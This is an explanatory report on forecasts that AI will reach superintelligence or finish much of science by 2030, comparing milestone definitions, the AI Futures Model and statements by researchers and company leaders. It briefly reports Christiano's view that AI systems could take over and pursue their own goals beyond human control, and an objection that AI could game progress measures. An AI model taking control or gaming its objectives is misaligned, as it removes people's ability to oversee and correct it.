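# Forecasts of superintelligence and completed science by 2030: the claims and the evidence

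## What the forecasts predict and what the terms mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Speculation about such machines is about as old as the field of AI, but predictions that they will arrive soon are newer. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that within a decade human-level AI went from far-fetched speculation to something many of the largest AI organisations aim to build in the next decade. Some forecasters and heads of AI companies expect AI to outperform the best human experts in every field by 2030, and a few expect it to finish large parts of science soon after.

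The leading forecasters predict less than the strongest claim, which is that by 2030 AI will reach the highest possible level of intelligence and science will have nothing left to discover. Their weaker claims use some of the same terms, so evidence for them can easily be mistaken for evidence for the strongest claim. For example, an AI that outperforms every living chemist could still be far below the highest possible intelligence, and might have centuries of work left in chemistry.

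### Levels of machine ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but different groups set different thresholds. Genewein and colleagues set theirs at the median human. They add that the first AI to reach it will be superhuman at many things, because current systems already are. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using the term. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps "AGI" as a loose label for a set of milestones and forecasts each one separately. But when the group plots its own past forecasts in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), "AGI" means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

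The group's earliest main milestone is the Automated Coder, AI useful enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the 2025 model, the company could dismiss every programmer, spend 5% of its computing power on the AI, and still move as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI. This compares AI alone with people alone, so programmers might still be worth employing alongside an Automated Coder.

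Research also requires deciding which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, a skill forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher has this skill too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. The milestone is still narrow, since it covers only AI research. It matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. If this loop packs many years of progress into a short time, the result is an intelligence explosion, and the higher milestones could follow quickly.

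Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them at once using half of the country's AI computing power. The group's model mainly tracks progress in AI research, and the group calls its method of estimating general ability from research ability very rough. The date for this milestone therefore depends on an extra rough estimate, unlike the date for the Automated Coder.

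The same group defines superintelligence as a system that is twice as far above the best human, in standard deviations, as the best human is above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the best human in some field were, hypothetically, four standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence would be twelve above it. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with organisations instead of individuals. Their superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They restrict the experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise the humans could in principle build a superintelligence first and use it to solve the problem. An AI at expert level in everything, but not above, would fall between their AGI and their superintelligence.

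Other writers use "superintelligence" more loosely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies it to AI that can fully automate AI research, or do all digital tasks. Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told NDTV that AI models are "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, while they still fall short in aspects of common sense. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* does not require all-round superiority. It argues that humans dominate the planet even though chimpanzees have better working memory, so AI need not beat humans at every task to count as superintelligent. This is a reasonable point about power, but if superintelligence already exists, the forecasts have nothing to predict. The stricter meaning, much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, is therefore the useful one here.

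Above superintelligence lies maximal general intelligence, the highest level possible. Whether that phrase picks out anything depends on what "possible" means.

### The theoretical maximum

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known mathematical answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a score:

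$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything observed and done so far and gives the next action. An environment, $\mu$, is whatever the agent deals with, such as a game, a puzzle or a market. It gives the agent observations and a numerical reward. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. The sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$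 (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weighting favors breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a very high reward in chess but little elsewhere, and chess has a small weight because it is complex. *Universal Intelligence* ranks Deep Blue below a crude program that only keeps statistics on which actions have earned rewards, because that program would earn a little in almost every environment.

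No agent has a higher $\Upsilon$ than AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, so AIXI is maximally intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, gives simpler hypotheses more initial weight, and revises the weights as observations come in. It then considers all the ways the future might go and takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

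No computer can run AIXI. One obstacle is $K$, because finding the shortest program that produces something requires knowing which shorter candidates ever finish running, and no general procedure can determine that. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more direct argument by contradiction. Suppose AIXI were an ordinary program. Then somebody could write an environment that runs a copy of AIXI to predict its next action, and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The environment would be computable, so AIXI would have it among its hypotheses and would learn to predict it. Because AIXI always takes the most rewarding option, it would then choose an action with a reward of 1, but the environment gives 0 for whatever action AIXI chooses.

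AIXI is also hard to approximate. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's exact behaviour. One reason is that no program can always tell whether two actions have exactly equal value. A program whose guesses settle does exist if the agent only has to come within a small margin of the best and future reward is defined slightly differently, but its user would never know how close the current guess was. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains in intelligence.

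AI therefore cannot reach the theoretical maximum by 2030 or any other date. Even at that maximum, AIXI is best only on average, across all computable environments weighted by simplicity, and other agents can beat it in particular environments. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates the difference between intelligence and success with a game in which a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "yes or no?" for each. Answering "yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player says "yes" without hesitation, not knowing that this time the answer means being shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

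### The practical maximum

A more practical ceiling is the most intelligence that physics and the available resources allow. Genewein and colleagues list several well-understood limits: the speed of light, which caps how fast information can travel; Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information; Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation; and the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy. They add that experiments that no simulation can replace run in real time, that building things takes time and energy, and that some problems remain intractable for any computer.

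These limits do not show how capable a superintelligence could be. The same report concedes that one cannot easily infer from them whether it could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The maximum also depends on the resources available. The most capable AI that could run on the data centres of 2030 would presumably fall far short of the most capable AI that could run on the matter and energy of a solar system, and only the latter comes near to "no further improvement exists".

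The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a related term, technological maturity, for the state in which a civilisation has capabilities close to the maximum feasible for economic productivity and control over nature. This differs from superintelligence, which describes how well a mind can think. A superintelligence could exist long before technological maturity, because factories and laboratories take time to build. A technologically mature civilisation might still lack knowledge that has no bearing on its technology, such as the grammar of a language that died out unrecorded.

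### Levels of scientific progress

The mildest claim about science is that AI will speed up discovery. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues that AI will do this by removing the limit on the number of researchers, since more chips mean more agents, which can work on many questions in parallel. According to the essay, the speedup should last for the next few decades, though diminishing returns may eventually set in.

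A stronger claim is that decades of progress will happen in years. In the best-known version, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, envisioned in 2024 that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. That is a speed-up of about ten times if 50 years is paired with five and 100 with ten. Biology would then be where it might otherwise have been around the end of this century, when biologists would presumably still have work to do. Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?* argues that one discovery can lead to dozens of new research projects, so faster discovery may well lengthen the list of open questions.

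Another claim is that AI will "solve" a whole field. The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything*, which announces a book-length plan written with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, grades fields on a six-stage scale. The top grade, "Solved", means that a service has become as boring and reliable as tap water. This is an engineering standard, and a field can meet it without complete scientific understanding, just as cities provided reliable tap water without needing a full theory of turbulence.

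"Complete science" can mean that nothing discoverable remains or that nothing important remains. The second meaning is easier to satisfy but depends on someone's judgement of importance. "Discoverable" also needs a rule for what counts. MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a project at the University of Michigan, separates three kinds of question: those whose answers are already hidden in existing data and theory, those that need heavy computation on a trusted model, and those that need new measurements. An AI that drew every conclusion from existing data would still leave the questions that need new measurements unanswered.

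### How near the forecasts come to the strongest claim

No serious published prediction of both maximal intelligence and completed science by 2030 has been found, although an obscure one may exist. The closest statements each cover only part of that claim.

The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* reports Musk's September 2026 forecast that AI will "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. The newspaper notes that "beat" is open to interpretation. The natural reading is that AI will outperform people in every field, which would make this a forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI or something above it. AI could outperform everyone in a field without completing it, just as chess computers have beaten every human for decades without solving chess.

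The AI Futures Project comes closest to describing a maximum level of intelligence, since growth in its model eventually levels off at "the limits of intelligence". But these limits are a modelling assumption, and the group does not forecast when AI will reach them. Its last forecast milestone is superintelligence. It finds that the limits usually make little difference to how fast the model reaches superintelligence, so in most runs they must lie well above that level.

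*Solve Everything* comes closest to forecasting completed science by 2030. It schedules mathematics, code and physics to be solved in 2026 and 2027, and chemistry, materials science and biology between 2028 and 2031. The full plan runs past 2030, to 2035, and it uses "solved" to mean meeting the tap-water standard.

### How to read a forecast date

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, so its date is only as clear as the milestone. Mowshowitz lists several events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the development of a system with certain abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart. For instance, a company might have a superintelligence in its data centre before any patient receives a drug that the system designed.

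Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. Lifland has since moved the forecast earlier. Testing forecasts like this takes a long series of them, since one outcome can hardly prove a forecast right or wrong. If a forecaster is good, about seven in ten of the events they give a 70% chance should happen.

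Two common summaries of such a spread are the median year, by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving, and the modal year, which is the single most likely one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades and "never". The modal year is 2028. The median is 2030, because the running total first passes 50% in that year. The median is later than the mode because the milestone could arrive decades after 2028 but not decades before it.

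Confusing the two has produced wrong headlines. As AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains, several newspapers compared the group's old modal year with the output of its new model and reported the difference as a delay. They also attributed that output to Daniel Kokotajlo, when it came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months, but the newspapers' comparison did not measure that change.

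"By 2030" is also ambiguous. It can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends, which from December 2026 is about three years away or about four. When the AI Futures Project charted its members' past statements, it entered "end of 2029" as 2030.0, a bare "2030" as 2030.5 and "December 2030" as 2030.95, all of which could appear in a headline as 2030.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and since August 2026 the group has made all its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the members had not thought much about the question before then, and that their published notes implied they were allowing for slowdowns when in practice some were not. A conditional forecast of this kind gives the chance of reaching a milestone if nobody deliberately slows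 AI development. Anyone who wants the overall chance must also estimate how likely governments or companies are to slow it.

Conditions matter most when a claim has several parts. In an invented example, a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance by the end of 2029 and, if it does arrive by then, gives complete science a 5% chance by the end of 2030. The chance of both is 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%. If the 50% assumed no deliberate slowdown, and the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out superintelligence by the end of 2029, the chance of both falls to 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.05, or 2%. The same forecaster could truthfully tell one interviewer that superintelligence by 2030 is about as likely as not, and another that complete science by the end of 2030 has a 2% chance.

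## The case for superintelligence by 2030

The case for superintelligence by 2030 depends mainly on AI that can do AI research. Some of its strongest supporters accept that current systems are still worse than people at most ordinary work. They expect the gap to close quickly once AI takes over the job of improving AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is mastering well-specified research tasks, which have a clear goal and a reliable way to check the result.
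2. AI research consists largely of such tasks, because researchers can test most ideas by training a model and measuring how well it performs.
3. Once AI does this research as well as the best humans, companies can run many copies of it at once, and several years of progress fit into one.
4. That much progress soon produces AI that outperforms human experts in every field, including fields where nobody can check results cheaply.

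Each step could fail even if the earlier ones hold. For instance, AI might become excellent at AI research but still make slow progress because chips are scarce and experiments take weeks.

### From mathematics to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gives one of the fullest recent versions of the argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November 2026. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Patel calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

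Patel used to expect a longer wait. On an undated episode of the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind over three months of debating the question and watching AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Language models now make discoveries in mathematics by connecting ideas. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Dario Amodei why they never did this in any field, despite knowing so much about so many.

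The philosopher Toby Ord points out that although AI is starting to automate proof, there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and argues that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value proofs mainly for the understanding they bring, and inventing group theory mattered far more than settling any one obscure conjecture. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can use a recipe that works without knowing why. Deep learning has advanced for about fifteen years without much new theory. Working through huge numbers of small questions would be enormously valuable in AI research, even though it does little for mathematics.

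The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking results. A computer can verify a formal proof with very little computation, but showing that a new training method works at full scale can tie up many chips. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also thinks machine learning resembles mathematics. But he calls it "messier" and says that computing power limits it more, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He adds that machine learning attracts much more attention and investment.

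Patel's main example is the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. A 2017 paper introduced it, but Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, believes people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh which other words in a text matter for the word it is processing. They had noticed that attention carried information across long passages and made it easier to train on many words at once. The 2017 design built the whole network around attention, dropped the word-by-word processing of earlier designs, and used several other parts that already existed. On this account, inventing it required persistence and the ability to combine known ideas, which Patel considers the particular strengths of current AI.

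The example shows that the parts were available. It shows less clearly that a search would have found the right combination without many experiments. In 2015 attention was one promising idea among many, and somebody had to choose it or test the others as well. An AI with mediocre research taste could compensate by running more experiments, but only if it had enough chips.

### Can narrow research skill produce general ability?

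Critics of the essay asked how progress on measurable tasks would produce AI that is good at everything. One of them, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can improve on without gaming them. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures of general progress already exist. The most established is how well a model predicts text outside its training data. He also suggests timing how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or testing whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. The relativity test would be hard to run because far less text survives from before 1700 than is needed to train a modern model.

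His better argument is that narrow inventions in AI tend to have general uses. Researchers built the transformer to improve machine translation, but it was also good at writing text and generating images. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, started with school mathematics and simple coding problems and later became useful in many other fields.

The need for better data could still be an obstacle if producing it takes experts from every field. Patel paid for a study of this question by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, who compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, data explained more of the improvement than model design did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better methods of generating artificial text, and machine learning researchers can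 do both without expertise in other fields. The study did not cover later stages of training, where lawyers or biologists may still have to write the tasks and judge the answers.

Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as AI made in the roughly six years between GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-6. He concedes that GPT-6 is still a narrow system, which can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot replace his video editor. If those six years left AI worse than people at almost everything, as Patel says, it is not obvious that another six years' worth of progress would make it better than experts at everything. He expects the next jump to do more because it would start from a stronger system, perhaps GPT-7 or GPT-8, and would lead to AI that learns in the general way humans do.

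### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project has turned a similar argument into a mathematical model. The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. More effective compute makes AI more capable, which speeds up the research that improves the software.

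The model's first stage covers the automation of coding and ends with the Automated Coder. The model adds up the work of human programmers and AI agents, and the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. To estimate when AI will reach that milestone, the group needs a measurable trend that leads from today's AI to the Automated Coder.

The model originally used the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons and has also published a critique of how the model uses them. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing a single setting can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls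 whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the one before.

The AI Futures Project shares much of this concern, and in August 2026 it gave most weight to another trend, coding uplift. This is the number of times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. The waiting time is then

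$$t = d \, \log_2 \frac{u_{\text{AC}} - 1}{u_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time, $u_{\text{now}}$ is today's uplift and $u_{\text{AC}}$ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were a doubling time of 5 months, a present uplift of 2 and a final uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028.

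The present uplift is uncertain. One METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 would delay the Automated Coder to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 would bring it forward to about September 2027. The doubling time matters even more, since raising it from five months to ten would delay the Automated Coder to early 2030.

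The model's second stage covers research taste, which also improves as effective compute grows. With better taste, the same number of experiments yields more progress. Lifland's August settings assume that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times that of a median researcher. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher.

In the third stage, AI with superhuman taste improves the software, which improves its taste further. Progress keeps accelerating only if taste improves fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Since August, the model has also accounted for the time it takes to train a new AI before a new algorithm can help, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

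The authors then adjust the model's results using their own judgement. Lifland expects the later stages to go faster than the model does, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and producing chips. But he expects the Automated Coder later than the model does, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, another author, thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

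### How the group's dates have moved

The group's forecasts have moved later and then earlier again, and its main milestone has changed along the way.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder | Lifland's median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 |
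| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, according to all the authors |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The April 2025 dates come from the group's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research and sets off an intelligence explosion. The group set the story in 2027 because they considered that the single most likely year. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a more readable style, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that the other authors had later median dates than Kokotajlo. He suggested treating the scenario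 as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that fast.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one whose forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

Faster progress in coding then led to earlier forecast dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new METR data, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought the Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, but he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a personal judgement, so the new date is not based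 only on the measured trend.

The August update changed the methods more than the dates. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date for the Automated Coder from time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. He and Lifland still disagreed about how late it could arrive. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070.

November brought a much larger shift. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The biggest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then estimate the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher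 in six ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings.
- Extending the growth in the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. The authors warn that staff may overestimate the benefit.
- Anthropic has published a graph of how much of its research work AI does at each level of automation. Extending it gives late 2027.
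- The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and each extra point on it has recently brought a larger speed-up than the one before. Extending that pattern gives December 2027 if staff reports are accurate, or July 2027 if all meaningful automation came in the past twelve months.
- A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in around a year, provided that software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The Superhuman AI Researcher would then arrive sometime in 2027.
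- The last method runs the AI Futures Model and keeps only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. Their median is February 2027. Requiring also that the speed-up was only 1.2 times in May 2026 gives a later date.

The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because at least two of them rely on Anthropic's own figures or METR's estimate for Anthropic. The February 2027 date has especially weak support. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November, so the method behind this date discards nearly all the simulated futures and relies on the unusually fast ones. METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and if it is near 1.3 times, the method has kept the wrong futures.

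The authors say they published quickly because of the urgency, and that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions. They could not establish why their earlier model did not predict the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. Anthropic said the data was proprietary and could help its competitors.

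Some readers who share the group's general outlook do not accept its dates. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Kokotajlo does expect full superintelligence that year. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo also sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

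### Paul Christiano's forecast

Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, gave the Hinton Lectures on AI safety in Toronto in November 2026. His most quoted sentence is about AI takeover, which is different from the arrival of superintelligence. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a "high risk" of takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would run the world in pursuit of their own goals and humans could not stop them. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at about even. He says no quantitative model supports any such number.

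In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than humans at almost everything. That is a higher bar than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, to which the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance over a slightly longer period. His view is therefore closer to the group's than it would seem from the difference in percentages alone.

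In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano naming two developments that had shifted his view over the previous two months: AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and the METR report on Anthropic. Christiano thinks automated research could produce ten years of AI progress in one. He also admits that AI has moved much faster than he had predicted, and that this was already true a year earlier.

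In the second lecture, he said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. BetaKit reports that he saw no evidence of a slowdown within those four years, although the present pace cannot last forever. This longer forecast rests on weaker assumptions than the one-year forecast, because it mostly assumes that past progress continues.

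### What company leaders have predicted

In a September 2025 interview, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would be very surprised if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030, as quoted in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, June 2026). He also said that scientific discoveries humans cannot make on their own would start to feel like superintelligence to him, and that these could be very plausible within another couple of years. This prediction is weaker than it may seem, because an AI could meet that standard in mathematics while remaining poor at many other jobs.

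The same article reports Amodei's belief that AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers his February 2026 forecast for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning a very large number of AI copies that each match or surpass top experts in most fields. He expected it within a few years, possibly in 2026, and gave it a 90% chance within ten. A 90% chance by 2036 is compatible with a wide range of probabilities for 2030. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has invested more cautiously than Amodei's optimism would suggest. He adds that a company growing tenfold each year could go bankrupt if it bought too much computing power too early, so the caution does not prove that Amodei doubts his own forecast.

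In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who then headed Google DeepMind, had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about April 2030. This is the latest dated statement found on Hassabis's forecast, and it concerns AGI, a lower milestone than superintelligence.

In September 2026 Elon Musk made a bolder forecast, that AI will "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or 2028. In April 2025 the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* had summarised Altman, Amodei and Musk together as expecting AGI in three years (about 2028) and superintelligence in five (about 2030). Such summaries make the leaders appear to share a timetable, although they set different thresholds. They all also have a commercial reason to sound confident, since investors pay for the data centres.

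### How the predictions come apart

Suppose at the end of 2028 AI has done all the research at a leading AI company for a year, but the best lawyers and biologists still outperform it in their own work. The AI Futures Project would have been right about the Superhuman AI Researcher, and Altman would have been right about models that do things humans cannot. Musk would have been wrong, and so would Amodei if "almost everything" includes law and biology. Patel's forecast would have more than a year left, but his expectation that general ability follows soon after automated research would look weaker. Kokotajlo gave better-than-even odds to an event that would not have happened. Christiano gave superintelligence only a one-in-three chance of arriving within that year, so its absence would be consistent with his forecast.

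## The case that AI will soon finish much of science

Most forecasts about science cover the years after very capable AI arrives. Someone who expects fifty years of progress in biology to happen in five is therefore not necessarily predicting anything for 2030, because the five years begin only when the AI exists.

### What the forecasters have promised

Sam Altman made the most sweeping claim of any AI company head in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age". He wrote that "astounding triumphs", including "the discovery of all of physics", "will eventually become commonplace", as quoted by Capital Brief. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes his reason for confidence: "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." He gave no date and said that progress would come "incrementally". If he meant only the fundamental laws, physicists would still have plenty to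 do, since they already know the laws behind turbulence but cannot fully explain it. In September 2025 he made a nearer-term but much weaker forecast, that AI might soon make discoveries that unaided humans could not.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". That period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, which he sums up as a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thought this could happen as early as 2026. If it did, he expected the results 7 to 12 years after the essay, between late 2031 and late 2036.

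Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results he imagined, including preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. He also suggested that people might live to 150. In a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, he reasoned that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would be "on trend". The trend is a poor guide because much of the earlier gain came from fewer children dying, and that gain cannot be repeated.

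In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. In July he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress each year. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research. In August he expected early signs of progress within months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

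On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's CEO said AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) explains that he said this because Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way of editing genes. *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (Sina, 2026) adds his condition that AI could be applied at every stage of biomedical research and development. Five to ten years from September 2026 is 2031 to 2036, the same window as in his forecast two years earlier.

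In November, Amodei made a milder claim in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. He said that four diseases could stop being major unsolved challenges for medicine in under ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*. Good treatments could meet that standard without a cure.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, perhaps within about a decade. Two months later he made a forecast about engineering, saying that AGI would let people colonise the galaxy, with the work "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*).

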